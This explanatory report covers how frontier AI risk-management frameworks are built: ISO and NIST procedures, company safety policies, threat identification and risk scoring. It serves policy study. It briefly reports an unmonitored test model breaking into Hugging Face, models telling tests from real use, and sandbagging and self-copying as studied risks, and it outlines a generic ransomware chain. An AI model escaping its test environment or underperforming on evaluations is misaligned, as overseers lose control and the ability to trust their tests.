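# How risk-management frameworks for advanced AI are built, and whether they influence policy

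## What a risk-management framework for advanced AI contains

A risk-management framework for advanced AI is a written procedure that an organisation uses to identify how an AI system could cause severe harm, judge how serious each risk is, and decide what to do about it before training the system further or releasing it. These frameworks cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The harms they most often address are help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which would bring even more capable models sooner. Developers write frameworks for their own models, standards bodies publish general ones for any organisation, and researchers have proposed others for companies and regulators to adopt.

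Much of the method is older than AI. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have spent decades refining its terms and the order of its steps, and AI frameworks are hard to judge without some understanding of both.

### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a town is about to open a public swimming pool. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as deep water or the chlorine in the storeroom, however likely or bad that harm is. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, from a grazed knee to a drowning. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is over some period. *Risk* combines severity and likelihood, so a drowning expected once in fifty years can deserve more of the budget than grazed knees every weekend. A *safeguard*, or mitigation, is any measure that lowers the likelihood or the severity. A fence makes toddlers less likely to reach the water, and soft matting makes a fall hurt less. *Residual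 risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and a pool with water in it always has some.

Standards bodies define risk in two different ways. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be commercial, and includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take their sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but prefer the Guide 51 definition, because protecting human life is the main objective in their field. The choice of definition affects what counts as a safeguard. Insurance is an accepted way to treat a business risk, but it only moves the loss to someone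 else. It does not make harm less likely or less severe, so it is not a safeguard under the Guide 51 definition.

### The five steps

Ziosi and colleagues adapt the ISO 31000 process to AI in five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

In planning, the town decides what it is managing, including whether there will be school groups and whether the plan covers the car park. It also sets a criterion for what would count as safe enough. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. At the pool, this would mean that one lifeguard fainting must not be enough for someone to drown. A developer at the same stage decides which models the framework covers, whether use by its own staff counts, and how much risk it will accept. It helps to decide this early, since a criterion written after the results are in can easily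 be adjusted to fit them.

During risk identification, the team describes specific events that each hazard could cause. At a swimming pool, deep water is a hazard, and one such event is a child who cannot swim drifting out of the shallow end while the only lifeguard is treating someone else. For a frontier model, the hazard might be cyber capability, and the event might be a criminal group of modest skill using the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and lock the patient records. The team also records which existing controls should stop each event and what would happen if they failed.

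Analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of each event. The town can ask other pools how many rescues they had last summer, but the developer has to rely much more on tests of the model and on expert judgement. Evaluation then compares the estimates with the criterion from the planning step, and somebody with authority decides whether to open, stay shut or make changes first.

Mitigation means making those changes. The town hires a second lifeguard, redoes the analysis with the new staffing, and repeats the process until the residual risk is acceptable. If nothing it can afford gets the risk that low, the town keeps the pool closed. Record-keeping, monitoring and consultation continue throughout all five steps. The names of the steps vary between documents. What Ziosi and colleagues call "planning" is "establishing the scope, context and criteria" in ISO 31000, and what they call "mitigation"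 falls under its broader category of "risk treatment".

### Why frontier models strain the process

The planning step relies heavily on knowing what a system is for, and a frontier model has no single purpose. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations to state why they are building a system and who it will affect, and it provides for "use-case profiles" for sectors such as finance and healthcare. That works well for a program that reads X-rays. But the same frontier model may serve a student, a hospital and a fraudster, so the plan has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. Ziosi and colleagues judge the methods for anticipating misuse immature, partly because what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools that users connect to it and the software around it. They add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

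AI models also change faster than the frameworks used to assess them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

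Accident data are also scarce. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. Testing before release is meant to supply the missing evidence, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

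The breach in the title of Constantin's article shows how an error in the analysis step can lead to a missing safeguard in the next. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody had seen at the level below.

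### Company frameworks, general standards and research proposals

Companies use safety frameworks to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to develop further or to release without stronger protection. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes these as promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment if necessary.

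OpenAI applied this rule in September 2026. It concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find new software vulnerabilities and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without a human directing each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity, which required the company to apply stronger safeguards.

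The frameworks have much in common beyond the if-then core. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve published frameworks. All twelve cover safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the document. Eleven cover protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Nine include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to test for a model's full abilities. This is a serious omission in the other five, because a model can cross a threshold undetected if the test underestimates its abilities.

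On its own, a company's framework is only a promise, which the company can revise. Legislators have begun to change this. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. In the European Union, developers can follow a code of practice as one way to meet binding rules.

General standards give any organisation, in any sector, a consistent way to organise risk management. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on applying risk management to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system (the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work), and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. NIST arranges its framework under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Compliance with all three is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it, and each organisation sets its own criteria for how much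 risk is acceptable. The two ISO/IEC standards date from 2023, and Ziosi and colleagues class them as written mainly for narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task.

Research proposals aim to show what a better framework would look like, though nobody is bound to follow them. The most complete is probably *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at the nonprofit SaferAI. It has four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance, which correspond roughly to NIST's Map, Measure, Manage and Govern. Campos and colleagues object that company frameworks generally neither build on nor cite the risk-management literature, and that developers have not defined how much risk they will tolerate. They argue that without such a limit, risk can keep rising as capabilities grow and safeguards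 fall behind.

Campos and colleagues propose starting with a limit on harm, whereas a company usually starts with an ability that looks alarming and attaches safeguards to it. From that limit, they work back through step-by-step scenarios to the test results that should trigger action and the strength of safeguard that each result requires. Under their proposal, a developer that cannot reach the required strength must pause development. They also want most of this work finished before the final training run, leaving only measurement and an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers for afterwards. This order is more principled, but it depends on probability estimates that are hard to make because accident data is scarce.

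In practice, companies mix these categories. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. The document draws on ISO 42001, the NIST framework and METR's early proposal for responsible scaling policies. OpenAI also has a separate Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic likewise has both a Frontier Compliance Framework and a Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone assessing a promise by one of these companies needs to know which document it is in, because the legal duties may not apply equally to both.

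### From the first policy to late 2026

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The idea became an international expectation at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced by the British and South Korean governments. Four more signed later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating the thresholds at which risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The details of the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

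The deadline sped up publication. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) archives the public versions of these documents with their dates. Seven companies published for the first time within fifteen days in February 2025, from Meta on the 3rd to the chipmaker NVIDIA on the 17th. Only five had done so in the previous seventeen months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
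| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a beta version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| February 2025 | Seven more companies publish frameworks around the Paris summit |
| July 2025 | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears; the rules it supports apply from 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
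| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, in effect from 1 January 2026 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic issues version 3.0 of its policy |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework |

By Zhu's count in September 2026, twelve developers have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The total has not changed since February 2025. Anthropic had reached its ninth version by July 2026, while Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have each published only one.

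The companies without a framework matter more than the stable total suggests. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six signatories of the Seoul commitments still had no framework, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, never signed. In its July *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of outside experts graded nine companies, the Future of Life Institute urged Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) to publish a full framework.

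The Future of Life Institute found that four of the companies that publish frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. With that condition, an if-then commitment gives much less assurance than the version the companies signed in Seoul, because a developer whose safeguards aren't ready may no longer have to wait for them.

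## Identifying the threats

Risk identification turns a general worry about AI into a list of risk scenarios, each describing step by step who acts, what the model contributes and who is harmed. Drafters usually collect far more scenarios than a framework can handle, then cut the list down. Mistakes at either stage affect all the later work, because nobody scores, tests for or guards against a danger that isn't on the list.

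### Starting from a taxonomy

The quickest way to begin is to use existing records of threats. Taxonomies sort known dangers into categories, and Ziosi and colleagues point to several that cover AI, including the AI Risk Repository. They also mention public databases of past AI incidents. Many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, so they over-represent incidents that caught the public's attention, and none can include events that have not happened yet.

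Koessler and Schuett, whose 2023 review Ziosi and colleagues draw on, recommend taxonomies because they reduce blind spots and give everyone a shared picture of the risks. They also warn that a taxonomy can look more complete than it is. Someone who has worked through every category may think they have covered every risk, but the categories include only what earlier authors thought of.

A threat category is also much less specific than a scenario. "Loss of control" appears in laws and company policies on both sides of the Atlantic, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) found that some definitions include failures that already happen, while others apply only to far more advanced AI. The paper reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios, which it compared by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The resulting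 scale runs from "deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience, to human extinction. A framework that lists only "loss of control" does not distinguish between these outcomes. Duplicates presumably explain part of why 130 works yielded only 12 scenarios, but the small number suggests that many writers name the danger without describing how it would unfold.

Developers use threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity, to turn a broad category of risk into specific scenarios of who might cause harm and how. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, do this. An analyst can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, and work back to what a model would have to contribute. The analyst can also start with something a model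 does well and work forward to the harm it could cause. Good threat modelling usually does both, because working back covers only catastrophes that somebody has already imagined, and working forward tends to identify impressive abilities without making clear whom they could harm.

### Searching beyond the taxonomy

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make a system do something harmful. An open-ended exercise gives them no fixed list of harms to look for, so it can reveal dangers missing from the taxonomy. It helps to vary the testers' backgrounds, because a fraud investigator and a nurse will try different things. A successful attack is strong evidence and can justify adding a scenario to the list with little further argument.

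A red-teaming attempt that fails to produce a harmful behaviour is much weaker evidence about a threat than one that succeeds. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that testers often cannot tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, and they expect that testers usually fall short. Red teams also don't cover the range of possible threats systematically. Drafters can therefore use red-teaming results to add scenarios, but they shouldn't remove a scenario because a red team failed to produce it.

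A few days of adversarial testing will also miss harms that build up slowly across many users. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers look for these harms by studying how people use their models after release, or by consulting experts in fields that the framework does not yet cover. Others run tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how a crisis might develop.

### Systematic hazard analysis

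Safety engineers supplement inspiration with techniques that require an analyst to go through a system piece by piece. Each technique misses certain kinds of threats.

A *fault tree* starts from one bad outcome and works backwards through what would have to go wrong. At the swimming pool, a child drowns if the child reaches deep water and nobody notices in time. Nobody notices if the lifeguard is away or is treating someone else. The analyst joins causes with "and" where all of them must occur, and with "or" where any one is enough. If the causes are independent, their probabilities multiply at an "and", so a second barrier can greatly reduce the risk. Fault trees are good at exposing single failures that would cause the disaster on their own.

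Methods that combine the failure rates of a system's parts work less well for AI. Engineers can diagram a power grid as generators, lines and breakers, but Wisakanto and colleagues note that neural networks do not divide into parts like this. A model can also reach a bad outcome by a route that nobody put in the diagram. Its safeguards may not fail independently either, since one cleverly worded prompt may get past both the model's training to refuse and the filter behind it.

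*Failure mode and effects analysis* starts with the parts of a system. For each part, the analyst asks how it could fail, why, what would follow and which control should catch the failure. This suits the safeguards around a model, such as account checks, filters and alarms. Because the method takes the parts one at a time, it tends to miss combinations of small failures. It also misses harm that occurs when no part has failed in the engineering sense, such as when a model accurately answers a poisoner's chemistry question.

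In a related technique, the hazard and operability study, analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a process. For an AI agent's spending limit, "more" prompts them to ask what the agent could do with ten times the money. This can reveal dangers that nobody would think of as a breakdown, but only if the analysts know what the system is supposed to do, which is hard to specify for a general-purpose model.

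*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, treats accidents as failures of control. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the approach behind it for complex systems, where an accident can happen even when no component breaks. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to them. For each control action, the analyst asks whether harm would follow if nobody took it, if somebody took it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong moment, or if it stopped too soon or went on too long. Finally, the analyst works out why any of these failures might happen.

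OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face illustrates the kind of problem STPA can catch. Halting the test was a control action that somebody had to take in time. To do so, they needed information about what the model was doing, but the company was not monitoring it. An STPA diagram would show this missing feedback as a gap. Failure mode analysis could easily miss it, because that method examines how existing components might fail, and there was no monitor to examine. STPA is hard to apply where nobody is in control, for example once a developer has released a model's weights and strangers run their own copies. It also doesn't rank the problems it finds.

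Wisakanto and colleagues designed *aspect-oriented hazard analysis* for AI in particular, as part of a wider adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment. That is the method by which nuclear engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate how likely each one is. The AI version begins with four kinds of "aspect":

- *capabilities*, meaning what the system can do
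- *domain knowledge*, such as expertise in biology or human psychology
- *affordances*, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act
- *impact domains*, the parts of society or nature where harm would land

Each category divides into groups, then individual aspects, then clusters of hazards and finally single hazards. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, holds the others fixed and asks what harm becomes possible if that aspect reaches the highest level plausible for the system. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. The assessor also considers harm from competence, where a system succeeds at something nobody wanted, and from incompetence, where it fails at something people relied on. Finally, the assessor looks for aspects that make each other worse.

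This method finds threats that a list of abilities leaves out, especially the effect of giving a model new tools and the weaknesses in society that a model could exploit. It examines them in less depth, and Wisakanto and colleagues say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The entries at the bottom of the tree are only illustrations, so assessors have to supply the hazards that fit their own system, and they will supply fewer when they are tired. Checking interactions is also laborious, because a system with 50 aspects has 1,225 pairs and even more groups of three.

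A drafter with time for only two of these techniques would probably do best to use STPA on the company's procedures and the aspect-oriented method on the model.

### Cutting the list

Thorough identification can easily turn up hundreds of risks, while most company frameworks cover three or four domains. The Frontier Model Forum defends this narrow scope by arguing that developers handle most risks through ordinary policies, and that a safety framework adds scrutiny for the worst ones. The framework's remedies are drastic, up to halting development. The Forum adds that governments broadly agree about these dangers, whereas views of other AI risks may vary between cultures. These arguments are reasonable, but they come from the companies that would have more work to do if the list were longer.

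The Forum looks for four features in a risk. The model must add danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow. The harm must be severe and large in scale, the path to it must be credible, and the harm must either arrive too fast to stop or be impossible to reverse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies a similar test with five criteria. The company makes a capability a "Tracked Category", which it tests for before each major release, only if the risk is:

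- *plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm
- *measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm
- *severe*: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage
- *net new*: the same outcome, at that scale or cost or by that kind of actor, was out of reach with the tools of about 2021
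- *instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way

Four of the five criteria describe the danger itself, but measurability describes the state of testing, and not knowing how to measure a risk does not make it smaller. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second tier of "Research Categories" for dangers that may later qualify as Tracked Categories. These include sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. OpenAI promises to study these dangers and share summaries where feasible, which is much less than it promises for Tracked Categories.

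Anthropic's criteria resemble the others but also take account of past attacks. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or not very damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. The company also sets a very high threshold for severity. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed several thousand people would be severe by OpenAI's definition but might not meet Anthropic's.

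The EU's code of practice names four systemic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists them as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The lists differ more than the shared vocabulary would suggest:

| Danger | OpenAI, April 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | EU code | Anthropic, July 2026 |
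|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI acting against human control | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Yes, as part of autonomous behaviour | Not named separately | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No | No | Yes | No |

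### Disputes over dropped categories

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Until then, it had assessed before release whether a model might help to swing an election or run a propaganda campaign. The company argued that many of these problems need society-wide solutions, and that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It would instead rely on a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring misuse after release.

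In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that specialists disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called it a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several think tanks, objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children or people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw a wider problem if companies downgrade risks just as their models come close to posing them. But a safety researcher who asked not to be named thought OpenAI's terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with persuasion, because it is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Persuasion also has good uses. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found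 that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's removal of manipulation from its framework is defensible under its own criteria, because manipulation rarely kills thousands of people at once and nobody has a good test for it. Critics mainly object to the criteria, which favour sudden physical or economic harm over slow damage to politics. Even under these criteria, the case for removal has a weakness, since an election won by manipulation could be very hard to undo. The drawback of OpenAI's choice is that monitoring after release finds a manipulative model only when people are already using it.

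In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk down to a Research Category for quite different reasons. It said that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. These reasons concern how plausible and measurable the danger is, not how bad the harm would be. OpenAI expected nuclear risk to be substantially more severe than radiological risk, so it puts nuclear research first.

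Anthropic went further in February 2026 and removed both nuclear and radiological risks. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces an older threshold, which covered significant help to people with a basic scientific background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The July 2026 version of the policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund observe that the new policy does not explain the removal, and suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. The company's check against history would support that view, as no terrorist group has ever detonated a nuclear weapon, but that is an inference. This removal drew much less public argument than OpenAI's did. The main complaint is that Anthropic has not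 given its reasons, so outsiders cannot test them.

Cyber risk was more disputed. Anthropic had never made it a formal category, but earlier versions of the policy kept it under active assessment. Version 3.0 dropped the references to it. The company's August 2026 Risk Report covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that cyber risk was omitted. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought the company had to deal with them in practice. Anthropic itself seems to want regulators to address them, since its proposal for obligations on AI developers lists offensive cyber operations as one of four priority risks, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

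### One scenario, step by step

Suppose a drafter has kept "cyberattacks" on the list and now has to turn the word into a scenario. In it, a small criminal group with experience of fraud but no skilled programmer attacks small firms for money. The firms, such as dental practices and builders' merchants, have a dozen employees and no security staff.

| What the criminals do | What the model contributes | What might stop them |
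|---|---|---|
| 1. Get access to a capable model | Makes the later steps easier | Identity checks, refusals, account bans |
| 2. Choose firms that look poorly defended | Sorts through far more firms than the group could | Very little, since the information is public |
| 3. Get into a firm's systems | Helps to deceive staff or to find a known weakness | Staff training, software updates, stronger logins |
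| 4. Find the records the firm cannot work without | Makes sense of unfamiliar systems quickly | Limits on each account, alarms for unusual activity |
| 5. Lock or copy the records and demand payment | Handles many victims at the same time | Backups kept offline |
| 6. Collect the money, while the firm loses trade and its customers lose their privacy | Little or nothing | A recovery plan, quick help from the police |

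Writing the scenario out this way lets people challenge each step. A police officer might object that small firms rarely pay, or a dentist might point out that the practice can run on paper for two days. The chain also shows where safeguards belong. The criminals must complete all of the first five steps, so reliable backups at step 5 can stop the whole plan without any change to the model. Step 3 can be done in more than one way, so blocking one of them achieves less. If the model refuses at step 1, the group may just switch to another company's model or to one it can download, and the drafter should state which of these the scenario assumes.

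Bottleneck analysis also helps here. If the group could already deceive staff but never had the people to deal with forty victims at once, the model makes the biggest difference at step 5. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, supports examining every stage of an attack. Anthropic found that the danger was more pronounced across all the stages, where criminals can work faster and reach more targets with fewer resources, than in the writing of new attack code, which is what worries many commentators most. A drafter who wrote only "the model can develop exploits" would miss the other stages.

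### How a poor list gives itself away

The most common sign of a weak entry is that it names a capability but no actor or victim. OpenAI's framework has a good entry and a weaker one in the same table. Its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk concerns a novice with basic technical training, compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and names terrorism by non-state groups as the feared result. The matching threshold for cybersecurity concerns a model that removes "bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" and gives the result as an upset balance between attack and defence, without identifying the attacker or the victim.

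One way to meet OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", which the dental practice is not. On a strict reading, a model could automate attacks on thousands of small firms and stay below that part of the threshold. OpenAI's fuller internal threat models may cover this case, but a reader of the published framework cannot tell.

Ziosi and colleagues find the same imbalance across the industry. Many company frameworks focus on models' capabilities and tendencies, and pay less systematic attention to the tools, access and settings that turn a capability into harm. Apollo Research argues for starting from those external factors when assessing loss of control, partly because the science of measuring capabilities is still immature. A company can decide which systems an agent may access even if it is unsure how capable the agent is.

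A threat list can have other, less obvious weaknesses. If every entry involves a malicious outsider, the drafter has probably forgotten accidents and the developer's own staff. If every entry matches a test the developer already runs, the developer may have built the list around its tests. Another warning sign is a list of controls with no explanation of how they could fail, which is common in AI because few safeguards have been in real use for long.

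Safety engineers keep a risk register, which Ziosi and colleagues say should document the scope, the assumptions, the methods used to find each risk and every later change. Anthropic's policy has a public changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 describes the update as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a summary elsewhere, so someone who read only the changelog would not learn that nuclear risk had been removed. If a register kept each deleted entry, with the date and the reason, outsiders could revisit the decision to remove a risk when circumstances change.

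## Scoring severity and likelihood

Once risk scenarios are listed, someone has to estimate how severe and how likely each one is, because no organisation can guard against all of them equally well. The simplest methods sort risks into a few levels. More demanding methods give each risk a number, or model every step of a scenario and the uncertainty about it. These allow finer comparisons but need evidence that is often missing for frontier AI.

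### Ordinal scales

Scales such as "low, medium, high" or 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means they rank risks but do not measure the distance between them. A risk that scores 4 is worse than one that scores 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so adding or multiplying the scores can mislead.

Labels alone are not much use, since one assessor's "severe" may be another's "moderate". Wisakanto and colleagues therefore define six harm severity levels by thresholds and examples:

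| Level | Name | Deaths | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

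The gaps between levels widen towards the top. Level 2 starts at 20 times as many deaths as level 1, while level 6 starts at about 140 times as many as level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because harm from AI can cascade through society, turning a local incident into a global one.

The scale has parallel thresholds for money, unemployment, environmental damage and political disruption, so that assessors can compare unlike harms. At most levels, one death counts the same as $10 million in damage. (The published threshold of $40 billion for level 4 is probably a slip for $400 billion, which would fit that rate.)

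These exchange rates are value judgements, and they differ between scales. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a five-level scale. Its top level, "catastrophic", begins at a million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss, which equates one death with only $100,000. A $100 billion loss that killed nobody would reach the top of this scale, but only level 3 or 4 of the six on Wisakanto and colleagues' scale. Comparing two frameworks that both promise to prevent "catastrophic" harm therefore requires checking how each defines the word.

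Wisakanto and colleagues score likelihood on a nine-level scale, and most levels cover a tenfold range. The top level runs from 1 in 10 to certainty. Level 5, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, includes the chance that a natural pregnancy produces triplets. The assessor must also state a period, such as one year or five, because a 2% chance each year comes to nearly 10% over five years.

### The risk matrix

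A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Each cell contains a rating, often with a colour from green to red. Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix has ratings from 0 to 9. It is quick to use and easy to explain to a board, but it can put a smaller risk above a larger one, as these two invented risks show:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 50,000 | 100 million |
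| Probability | 20% | 0.5% |
| Severity level | 4 | 5 |
| Likelihood level | 8 | 6 |
| Matrix rating | 8 | 7 |
| Probability × deaths | 10,000 | 500,000 |

Risk A gets the higher rating, although risk B has fifty times the expected deaths. The error occurs because the levels are wide and the matrix ignores where in a level each risk falls. Risk A is just above the minimum for severity level 4, while risk B is far above the minimum for level 5.

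Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, made this criticism in 2008. He showed that matrices can rate smaller risks above larger ones, and that they can do worse than chance when more severe harms tend to be rarer, as is usually the case in a list of AI risks. Cox also objected that matrices give the same rating to very different risks. In Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix, the cell for severity level 5 and likelihood level 7 ranges from a 1% chance of 3.5 million deaths to a 10% chance of almost 500 million, more than a thousandfold difference in expected deaths.

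People who still use matrices reply that the precise figures in such examples do not exist in practice. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that broad bands make estimates manageable and guard against false precision about events that have never happened. Suppose nobody knows whether the probability of risk B is 0.5% or 0.005%. The expected number of deaths is then either 500,000 or 5,000, so risk B could be much larger or somewhat smaller than risk A. In the matrix, the same hundredfold uncertainty changes risk B's score only from 7 to 6.

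Defenders also see a rating as a prompt for discussion. In Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook, assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each rating. When they disagree, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that someone can justify. The summary reports the highest-rated scenario in each group, so that many minor risks don't dilute a serious one. The drawback is that twenty scenarios rated 6 look the same as one unless the reader checks a separate tally.

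The defence of the matrix is strong for a first sort of a long list, but much weaker when two risks must share a budget. A drafter should then multiply each risk's severity by its likelihood, even if the figures are rough, to check that the matrix has not reversed their order.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of each scenario multiplied by its severity, summed over all the scenarios:

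Expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + (p₃ × s₃) + …

If one scenario has a 2% chance each year of killing 500 people and another has a 50% chance of killing four, their combined expected harm is 10 + 2 = 12 deaths a year. A safeguard that halves the probability of the first scenario saves five lives a year on average, and this benefit can be compared directly with the safeguard's cost.

Adding risks together is valid only if they do not overlap. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. If those 18 risks were separate and independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least about 85%. But the categories overlap. An AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", as Saeri and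 colleagues point out, so adding the two would count the same disaster twice.

An average also doesn't show how harm is distributed across possible outcomes. A certain loss of 100 lives and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million have the same expected harm, but few governments would treat them alike. Analysts can also report the probability that harm exceeds some amount, such as the chance of more than a million deaths in a decade, though this requires modeling the full range of outcomes.

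### Putting numbers on the cyber-crime scenario

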